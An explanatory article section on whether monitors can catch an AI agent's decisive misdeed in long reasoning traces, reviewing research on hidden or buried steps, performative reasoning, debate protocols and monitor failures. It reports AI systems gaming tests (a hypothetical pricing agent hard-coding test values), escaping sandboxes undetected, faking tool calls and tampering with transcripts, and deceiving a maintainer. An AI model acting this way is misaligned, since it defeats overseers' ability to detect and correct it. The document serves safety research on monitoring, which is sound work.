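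These instructions specified what kind of thing the model should disclose. In the tests of hints and suggestions, they also called for longer reasoning, because the organism otherwise wrote so little. An operator could tell the pricing agent to report any code that treats a test order differently from a customer's. An agent that leaves out such details from habit might well comply. But an agent that is deliberately hiding the lookup table can ignore the instruction, and Yong and colleagues caution that their results don't establish a reliable defence against an adversarial model.

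### Two abilities are growing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, published evidence in December 2026 that newer models are gaining the abilities needed to leave a step out of their written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, writing that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site Ifeng reports the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* ("AI has learned mental arithmetic, and can it also dodge monitors?", 2026).

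Models are getting better at solving hard problems without written working. AISI rated mathematics problems by how long a student at a high competition level would need to solve them. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had solved problems rated at about 6 minutes at best.

Yong and colleagues cite an estimate by Gould and colleagues (2026) that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought has roughly doubled each year. At that rate, going from 6 to 40 minutes, or about 2.7 doublings, would have taken more than two and a half years. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but it gives an idea of how large Astra's jump was. In the physics experiment, monitors benefited when a side task forced gpt-oss-20b to write out its work. A model like Astra may do such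 a task without leaving any trace in its reasoning.

The other trend is that recent models did better than earlier ones when AISI told them to omit specified content from their reasoning. They still struggled to keep the content out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The pricing agent's trace, at over 20,000 words, is about long enough for this limit to matter. According to Ifeng, AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use.

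A third experiment tested how well a monitor can catch a model from its actions alone, as it would have to if the reasoning revealed nothing. AISI had models try to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

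As with written reasoning, the monitor did best when the misbehaviour took a lot of work. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

OpenAI reports the same trend. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which states that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors and that this was unintentional.

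### Where the two abilities come from

OpenAI's November 2026 study traced both abilities through the making of a model. It linked reasoning without a chain of thought mainly to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at that stage is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual i-th token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely tokens.

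Pachocki and colleagues found that both lower perplexity and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post that collects further evidence, also describes a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a written chain of thought. A plausible reason is that texts often state a conclusion without the working, so a model must reach the conclusion internally to predict them well. Developers can hardly stop lowering perplexity to keep their models monitorable, because lowering it is the main purpose of pretraining.

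According to Yong and colleagues' account of the OpenAI study, models of Astra's class gained more control over their chain of thought later, during reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained a "student" model on traces written by a more controllable "teacher", the student also became more controllable. A developer who trains new models on the output of older ones could therefore spread the ability without noticing.

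The effect of reinforcement learning appears to contradict OpenAI's March results, in which OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, lost more than 90% of its controllability score while training on mathematics. The two studies used very different models and probably very different training tasks. Training on mathematics doesn't reward a model for following instructions about style, whereas broader training might. Whatever the cause, the March result no longer supports the hope that reinforcement learning generally keeps controllability low.

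Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. Both measure what a model can do, but a monitor's success also depends on what the model does by habit. A model that could solve a 40-minute problem without written reasoning may still write the solution out. Conversely, the model organism stopped mentioning side tasks before anyone asked it to hide them.

Controllability tests measure how well a model obeys a user. OpenAI describes this as a practical substitute for an ideal test, which would examine whether models that naturally pursue bad goals can shape their reasoning to evade a monitor. A model with low controllability can still become hard to monitor. If training penalises certain thoughts in the trace, for example, the model may stop writing them without gaining any general control over its reasoning. High controllability doesn't necessarily make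 a model opaque, since the model organism used the same ability to disclose more when the researchers asked it to.

### Two effects of length

Monitors missed the same misdeed more often when researchers surrounded it with harmless coding sessions, but they caught more side tasks in longer agent runs. The added coding sessions contained no evidence of the misdeed, whereas each new passage of reasoning about a hidden task could reveal it.

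A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Let m be the number of passages in which the agent works on the hidden task, s the chance that any one of them states it openly, and r the chance that the monitor notices an open statement. If these chances are independent,

catch rate = 1 − (1 − s·r)ᵐ

The table uses invented values. It assumes that the monitor notices 90% of open statements in a short trace and only 30% in a long one.

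| Trace | m | s | r | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, one open statement | 1 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Long because of filler, one open statement | 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Short, the agent usually omits the task | 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Long because of filler, the agent usually omits the task | 1 | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Long because the hidden task needs 20 passages, each usually silent about it | 20 | 20% | 30% | 71% |

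In the last row, the monitor reads no better than in the other long traces and the agent is as secretive as in the two rows above, but the agent has to keep its secret 20 times. Assuming that its slips are independent overstates the catch rate here. If an agent has learned never to mention the task, s is zero and a longer trace doesn't help the monitor. If the slips are partly correlated, the catch rate would fall somewhere between these two cases.

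Burying a step resembles the row with one open statement and a lot of filler. If the pricing agent states its cheat once at step 137 and then adds another 200 steps about rounding, m stays at 1 and r can only get worse. So the reassuring results on long agent runs don't apply to a buried step, unless the cheat needs long reasoning or the agent keeps returning to it.

The discouraging results don't carry over either. The researchers' reading of transcripts suggests that when GPT-5.5 missed the organism's side tasks, the organism had usually left them out of its reasoning, so those misses don't show how often a monitor overlooks a task that is stated. The score counts both kinds of miss the same way. To distinguish them, a study would have to check every missed trace for an explicit statement of the task and report the two counts separately.

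Omission also demands more control over the text than burying does. The model must leave the cheat out at every point where it would naturally come up, which is hard when it reasons about the cheat at length. To bury the cheat, the model can state it once and carry on, and if its work is long-winded anyway, it doesn't need to control its text at all. AISI's finding that models struggle to omit things over tens of thousands of words therefore applies only to omission. In transcripts of similar length, beyond 50,000 tokens, some monitors could barely tell malicious sessions from innocent ones. So a trace may become too long for the model to keep the cheat out of it at about the length where the monitor starts to overlook what the model has written.

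## Can the decisive step be told apart from the text around it?

A monitor could skip most of a long trace if it could locate the decisive step. Researchers have tested which passages change a model's answer and found that much of the text has no effect. But the passages that do change the answer are hard to recognise by reading, and they may not be the ones an overseer needs to find.

### Cutting, resuming and looking inside

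Suppose a model works through a multiple-choice question in 100 steps and answers B. In forced answering, researchers cut off the trace after a given step and make the model answer immediately. If it answers B after step 10 and after every later step, the last 90 steps probably did not decide the answer.

In resampling, researchers have the model continue many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs. If 40 of 100 continuations from just before step 30 end in B, and 95 of 100 from just after it end in B, step 30 had a large influence. This takes a lot of computation. With 20 continuations from each of the pricing agent's 200 steps, the model would write about 60 million tokens, 2,000 times the length of the trace.

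A method that takes less compute is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes). A probe can run at every token, but it requires access to the model's internals. It shows that the activations contain the answer, but this doesn't prove that the model has stopped considering alternatives.

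### Answers that come early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied forced answering and probes to two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also showed each partial trace to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer, if any, the model had committed to. They call the reasoning performative when a probe can already predict the final answer but the monitor can't, because the text still reads like deliberation although the model's answer is apparently already fixed.

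The result depended on question difficulty. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly require recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice accurately almost from the first step, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the trace, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a gap remained on the harder questions. Smaller models in the DeepSeek-R1 family, for which the same questions are harder, settled on an answer later.

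In 215 of 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident before DeepSeek-R1 began reasoning and stayed that confident throughout. On one question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the final answer barely changed.

To estimate how much text was dispensable, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was confident enough and used the probe's answer. On MMLU-Redux, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, with a lower confidence threshold, it saved 50% and again kept 97%. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%.)

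Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when the correct answer emerged internally and when it appeared in the text, using nine smaller open-weight models and seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate state into word probabilities as if the computation ended there. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had an internal probability above 0.3 and whether it had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed at only 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches that their detectors recorded, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model kept writing.

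Two further tests suggest that much of this later text contributes little to the answer. When Li and colleagues cut traces at such steps, the models' accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut at random steps. Replacing the text of such steps with borrowed text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing comparable neighbouring steps lowered it more.

The 61.9% figure is rough, though. The text check counts an answer as soon as the trace mentions it, even if the model is about to reject it. Both checks also follow only the correct answer, so a model that never finds it and never writes it counts as perfectly aligned. This could inflate measured alignment on hard problems.

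Difficulty also explains less here than in *Reasoning Theater*. Agreement was between 0.70 and 0.81 for all nine models on GPQA-Diamond, but between 0.04 and 0.37 on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output answered 98.3% of the puzzles correctly with an agreement of 0.33. Across the settings Li and colleagues compared, agreement tended to be lower where a written chain of thought improved accuracy more. The planning puzzles account for much of that correlation, so it may not hold generally.

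### Can a reader see where the answer was settled?

The monitor in *Reasoning Theater* lagged behind the probe because the models had not yet written down the conclusion they had reached. This resembles omitting the decisive step more than burying it in other text.

The text contains some clues. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden realisation in 4.5% of steps in ordinary traces, but in only 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout. Traces with more of these remarks are therefore more likely to reflect real uncertainty, but the remarks don't reliably mark the turning point. Boppana and colleagues checked whether they came within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's output, and found that the pattern varied with the model, the question set and the size of the window.

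Li and colleagues had three model judges classify mismatches from the text alone. The judges mostly agreed, but they labelled 82% of the cases as premature convergence, in which the model settles on an answer at least two steps before stating it. The detectors had more often recorded idle writing after the answer was settled. Both labels describe early commitment, so the judges may have detected that the model settled early but misclassified the role of the steps that followed.

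A reader who learned to recognise idle text in one model might also do badly on another. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, idle continuation made up 57.6% of the recorded mismatches. In the DeepSeek-R1 distillation built on the same base architecture, it made up 37.4%, while confident disagreement between the internal signal and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

### Finding the first false step

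Overseers usually care more about where a model's reasoning went wrong than about when it settled on an answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors can find where the reasoning went wrong. Three frontier models answered 79 very hard physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 traces with no planted errors. Physicists and a pair of debating AI models looked for the first false statement in each trace, and the lead author settled disagreements. In 24 traces, the final answer was right although the reasoning contained an error.

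Those 24 are the closest to reward hacking, because the output looks fine and only the process is faulty. Eight monitors then judged the traces with and without the reference answer. The shares below are averages across the monitors, and some are calculated from the published figures.

| Traces | Flagged without the reference answer | Flagged with it |
|---|---|---|
| 83 with a wrong answer | About 65% | About 95% |
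| 24 with a right answer and a reasoning error | About 52% | About 44% |
| 130 with a right answer and no error | About 35% | About 24% |

Without the reference answer, the average monitor flagged about half of the traces in the middle row, but also a third of the sound ones. Giving monitors the reference answer made them look much better overall, but nearly all of the improvement on faulty traces came from cases where comparing the two answers was enough. In the middle row, the share flagged fell from 52% to 44%, which could be chance. A program that only compared the final answer with the reference would catch 78% of all faulty traces with no false alarms, but would miss all 24 in the middle row.

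Monitors were worse at locating an error than at suspecting that one existed. They named the exact first false step in 26% of the faulty traces without the reference answer and in 38% with it. Some of that failure comes from the difficulty of the task, since pairs of expert annotators in a pilot chose the same step only 43% of the time. On 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final judgement all agreed on the step, the monitors found it 38% of the time without the reference answer.

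Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false information about the answer. When they presented a trace's own wrong answer as the certified correct one, monitors flagged the same trace 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact false step without help, but it passed the trace in 98 of them after being given the false answer. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the eight without help, fell from flagging 83% of these traces to 19%. When the researchers instead certified a wrong answer that conflicted with a sound trace, monitors flagged the trace 58 points more often, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a step in the reasoning.

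The pricing agent's passing tests could work like the false certificate. A monitor that takes them as a sign that the result is right may accept step 137, even if it would have flagged the same step without them. But the evidence for this effect is indirect, because it comes from ordinary physics mistakes, and no model had shaped its reasoning to get past a monitor.

### Right answers from invalid working

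A monitor could check the working mechanically if every step had an exact definition, as in the synthetic set of school mathematics problems used in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). In one example, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that uses the number of manatees per marsh where it should use the number of glands per manatee still gets the right total, because both are 21. The arithmetic is correct, so a monitor can find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

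The researchers trained a small model, about the size of the original GPT-2, only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. Its right answers came with an invalid trace 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of the time (750 of 2,376) on problems with 23. Of those 750 invalid traces, 384 passed every check a reader could make without looking at the problem.

Luck explains some of the right answers with invalid traces. All quantities in these problems are remainders after division by 23, and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. On the hardest problems, excluding those where the model gave both a right answer and a valid trace, about 30% of its answers were still right. So perhaps half of these right answers needed no useful computation.

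Invalid text can also be useful to the model that writes it. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces whose opening sentences, about a fifth of each trace, were scrambled into an unreadable block of tokens. None of the model's own traces passed the checker, but the readable part was evidently enough, since the model answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces and 17.7% for one trained to answer without a trace.

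These models are tiny and had no incentive to conceal anything, so the percentages don't carry over to frontier systems. The limit on what can be detected from a trace alone probably does. The checker found the subtler errors only because it had a complete list of which quantities depend on which, and no such list exists for a pricing program.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the cases so far, someone with enough information could point to the false step. Research on AI debate has produced cases in which nobody can, including whoever wrote the argument. In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. They break a large claim into smaller ones, then keep splitting the one they disagree on until they reach something the judge can check.

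*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials of this procedure in which people debated physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew had to be wrong, although neither knew where the error was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Logic provides a compact example. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

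- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Exactly one is false in either case, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. A debater who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which assertion is false. A slightly different split turns each assertion into two more and still leaves only one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, and checking 20 of them at random finds the false one 2% of the time.

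An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct too. The honest argument may also depend on hundreds of steps being correct, and the opponent can always say that there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few.

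The pricing agent's cheat is an easier case, because the agent knows what it did. Obfuscation would matter more if the shop asked an agent to argue that new software could never overcharge a customer. The agent could produce a thousand plausible steps without knowing which one is wrong, so even a complete record of its thinking would not show where the error is.

### Making the author bet on the flaw

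*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that an honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until a human judges the final subclaim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong.

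A prover gains little from a flaw that it can't locate. Suppose it offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01.

An honest prover can win as well, but only with a stable argument. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth, stability requires that

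P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Take the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning it means discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 0.4% chance. An argument of 200 steps that must all be right has ρ = 200, and the same 0.1% per step can put the conclusion in doubt by up to 20%.

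The protocol guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With five levels, that is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and one in 64 trillion for ρ = 200, far too little to learn from. The estimator can defeat an unstable argument, whether true or false, by assigning every step a slightly lower probability, so the protocol stays safe by rejecting some correct arguments.

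Stability isn't the only condition. The honest prover must know the answer to every subclaim it raises, and the estimator must have roughly the same knowledge and abilities as the prover. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions and not for each one. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so developers would have to find one by ordinary training. (An early version of the main theorem also contained an error, which three additional researchers found and corrected.)

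Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that it is an open question how often honest arguments are stable in practice. In a reply to their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem, because the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Her objection seems correct, and many safety arguments are of the kind the condition excludes.

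*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the other limits with a newer protocol, in which the opponent either shows that an argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim at random, using calculated odds. If the first debater falsely claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion by majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so one random pick finds a misdescribed paper at least a quarter of the time. If the debater claims only 50 of 99, a single bad paper could reverse the result, and the opponent wins by pointing that out. This guarantee holds for each question separately. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgements as a black box, so debate cannot verify fragile arguments unless researchers can say more about how people judge.

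An early attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, and the two settled into uninformative or exploitative behavior instead of truthful argument. Both started from a model with only one billion parameters, and the researchers trained the estimator directly on the accuracy of its probabilities rather than on the outcome of the debate. The result shows that this kind of training can fail in practice, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

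### Deciding the outcome and doing wrong

Debate protocols test whether a conclusion is true, but the pricing agent's claim that its tests pass is true even though it cheated. If the tests were going to pass either way, a probe that predicts the outcome would show no change at step 137.

Researchers could track the agent's behavior instead, by resuming it from different points in the chain of thought and counting how often it hard-codes the charges. Even then, the largest change in that rate may come at an innocent step. The figures here are invented.

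| Last step kept | What the agent has just written | Continuations that hard-code the charges |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | It will try one more fix | 10% |
| 120 | The fix failed and it has no more ideas | 80% |
| 136 | A note about rounding | 82% |
| 137 | It will hard-code the three values | 99% |

Step 120, where the agent admits that a fix has failed, has by far the most influence, but an honest agent should make the same admission. The agent chooses to cheat at step 137, which adds only 17 points because the agent was already likely to cheat by then. An overseer who received only step 120 would have no reason to object.

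A step can also be wrong without affecting the result. Suppose an agent opens a file of confidential answers, then ignores it and solves the problem itself. Removing that step would leave the answer unchanged, so every test of influence would class it as idle. The physics traces contain a harmless equivalent. Of the 24 errors behind right answers, Yeadon and colleagues judged only two to be substantive failures in the argument for the answer. The other 22 were side remarks, slips that didn't change the result, or mistakes the model made while exploring or later repaired.

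This limits how far a monitor can use early commitment to decide what to skip. If an agent settles on its answer at step 30, most of the next 170 steps may add nothing to it. But the agent can still delete a colleague's files at step 137, and a monitor that stopped reading at step 30 would miss the deletion.

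## Do models hide decisive steps without being told to?

In most experiments on omission, researchers told a model to hide something or trained it to control its reasoning. Nobody does either to the pricing agent, but its trace could still omit the lookup table. The agent might not write down everything that influences it. Its training might have rewarded traces that look innocent. Or it might hide the cheat on purpose because it predicts that a monitor will read the trace.

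There is strong evidence that reasoning traces mislead by accident and moderate evidence that training can make them misleading. There is little evidence that deployed models hide reasoning steps because they expect someone to read their reasoning, although agents have falsified records of their actions because they expected a reader.

### A passing remark and an order

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* compares how models behave with and without an instruction to hide. The researchers gave seven reasoning models ordinary tasks and added an irrelevant nudge, such as a remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In the implicit version they mentioned the nudge only in passing, while in the explicit version they told the model to act on it and hide that it had.

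A monitor built on GPT-5 then read the traces. This was an easy task because the researchers told it exactly which nudge to look for. The table shows how often it caught the nudge when the nudge had changed the model's behaviour. The last column shows the rate with an added ordinary instruction that a developer might use to reduce bias, such as to concentrate on practical factors.

| Task | Explicit order | Passing remark or pattern | Passing remark plus developer's guidance |
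|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Very hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | About 19% | Not tested |
| Choice of a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Nudges changed the models' behaviour even without an instruction. In the everyday choices, a passing remark reversed 31% to 53% of decisions, depending on the model. In the multiple-choice questions, the nudge was a consistent pattern in the position of the correct answers to the worked examples, and it changed 10% to 34% of answers.

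The explicit version was easier to monitor in three of the four settings, even though the models were told to conceal the nudge. They tended to write about that instruction. A passing remark gives a model less to discuss, so it can change a decision without appearing in the trace. Most tests of monitors use models that have been told to misbehave or given an incentive to, so the catch rates may overstate how often monitors would catch unprompted behaviour.

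The size of the gap varies a lot. There was no gap when the models chose a software library. On multiple-choice questions, where the overall rate was low, the monitor caught 75% of the changed answers from Grok 3 Mini and an average of 5% from the other six models.

The effect of the developer's guidance is more worrying for everyday use. In the two-option choices, telling models to concentrate on practical factors cut the catch rate to between 2% and 7% for every model but barely reduced the number of reversed decisions. The models stopped mentioning the remark but still acted on it. With prompts like these, some traces discussed the nudge and explicitly dismissed it even though the model's behaviour had changed, so a monitor that accepts the dismissal will wrongly clear the model.

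Misreading by the monitor probably doesn't explain most of its misses. People who labelled 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts agreed with it 88% of the time. The monitor had only summaries of the three Claude models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. But in the everyday choices, it caught at most 40% for any model.

The researchers also tried nudges that the model had to infer. They scattered a chain of facts through the prompt, and the model had to connect them to learn, for example, that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws, rather than being told so directly. On the nudges that they could rewrite this way, the catch rate in everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for Grok 3 Mini. Most models had to write out the connection when the chain had six links, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't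 have to until it had 15. More capable models may therefore keep longer chains out of their text.

In these cases, models omit influences on their choices rather than harmful acts, and they can do so without intending to deceive. The pricing agent could likewise omit its reason for cheating from its trace, but the lookup table has to appear in the code.

### Traces and final answers

Models mention many influences in their reasoning that they leave out of their answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. For the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint, Young searched the reasoning trace and the answer text separately for words connected with the hint.

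| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers, while only 24% of DeepSeek-R1's responses had them in the trace alone. Results also varied by type of hint. Responses that followed a professor's hint usually acknowledged it in both the trace and the answer, but 63% of those that followed improperly obtained information mentioned it only in the trace.

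A monitor that read only answers would miss most of these cases, while one that read the traces would find some relevant wording in 88% of them. The difference is encouraging for trace monitoring, but keyword matching probably exaggerates it. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "consistent" and "pattern", also appear in ordinary reasoning. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of containing one by accident, a trace of 100 sentences would match 63% of the time and an answer of three sentences only 3%. Accidental matches are less of a problem for words such as "stolen" and "leaked", which a model has little other reason to write in a multiple-choice test.

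A trace with a matching word doesn't necessarily disclose the influence either. It counts whether it defers to the professor or calls the professor mistaken. Some models would also have chosen the hinted answer without the hint. These looser criteria, and hints that are harder to ignore than a remark about an airline, may explain why Young found signs of the influence in so many more traces than the implicit-influence study did.

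Young suspects that the difference between traces and answers is a by-product of training that rewards only the answer, not deliberate deception.

### How training could favour innocent-looking traces

Rewards could shape the reasoning trace as well as the answer. Suppose developers give the pricing agent a reward of 1 when its tests pass, but 0 if a monitor flags its reasoning. An honest repair passes the tests 40% of the time, so its average reward is 0.4, ignoring false alarms. Cheating always passes the tests, but if the monitor catches 90% of the cheats that the agent states openly, the average reward for open cheating is only 0.1, so training discourages it.

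But if the monitor catches only 20% of cheats that come with innocuous text, those cheats get an average reward of 0.8, twice as much as honest work. Training then favours an agent that cheats and writes a harmless-looking trace. For honest work to get the highest reward in this example, the monitor must catch more than 60% of the best-disguised cheats. The agent can learn to disguise its cheating without understanding any of this, as long as it sometimes produces both kinds of trace, because training reinforces whichever gets more reward.

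Developers can put indirect pressure on a reasoning trace without penalizing it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit that developers reward in answers, such as sounding careful and compliant, may spread to the reasoning. Developers can also apply pressure if they compare several versions of a model and keep the one whose traces contain the fewest alarming passages. That version may have fewer such passages because it misbehaves less or only because it writes less about its misbehavior.

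Several experiments support parts of this account. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues as evidence that penalizing particular content in a trace can lead models to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up. Howe and Carroll's models learned to rationalize even though their rewards didn't directly depend on the content of their reasoning. In a preliminary test on models that had learned reward hacking, *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* found that the catch rate for an OLMo model fell as training continued.

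It is less clear how much this affects frontier models. Anthropic has disclosed that graders saw chains of thought during some of its training. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, summarises this as "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". A model could learn innocent-looking reasoning from this exposure, but the exposure alone doesn't establish that it did. To find out, a developer would have to train comparable models with and without the exposure and test how often each one's chains of thought reveal the same misbehaviour.

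### Agents that expected a reader

*Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha, 2026) studied agents that had been told to pursue a covert side task. The agents occasionally inferred that a monitor was reading their reasoning, and some then considered how to avoid detection. Because they had been told to act covertly, this is weak evidence about whether models hide steps spontaneously.

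Better evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chains of thought.

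The agents had worked out how to generate flags without doing the hacking. But they wrongly believed that a model would read their transcripts, find the first mention of the flag and disqualify them if they had obtained it improperly. That first mention was the decisive step, and many agents looked for ways to hide it or to stage a success that looked legitimate. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 50% did under a looser definition.

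About 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls, in which the record shows one command but the computer ran another. Those Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. By 13 July, when the period they studied ended, the agents had not found a way to erase an earlier mention of the flag.

The agents described these plans openly in their reasoning. One considered creating a log with a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the evaluator to find. The reasoning also showed that, in every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the tampering was meant to fool the automated scorer, not people.

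So these agents did try to hide a decisive step because they expected a reader, but they did it by falsifying the record of their actions and showed little interest in changing their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they raise is that the agents learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, training on chains of thought could remove the evidence that made the plot so easy to follow.

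The incident also came close to accidental burying, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. A search with GPT-5.6 Sol found faked tool calls in 96 transcripts but missed several other cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the complexity of the tampering, which often ran in background processes. The transcripts were long because of the work itself, and the agents had disguised the commands, so these misses aren't examples of an agent burying a plainly stated step in filler.

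### Open misconduct elsewhere

Other recent incidents also left plenty of evidence. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) concludes that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers, because they leave so much evidence in their reasoning traces and logs. In one case Rein cites, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address system. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

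On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident while testing agents with internet access and some safety filters switched off. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. According to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026), the institute ran the task 122 times and found problems in 10 runs. In October, AISI published an examination of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, pursued the attack.

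These agents deceived a person outside the test, but we can't infer from this whether they hid anything from a monitor. An agent can invent a false identity while describing the plan openly in its reasoning.

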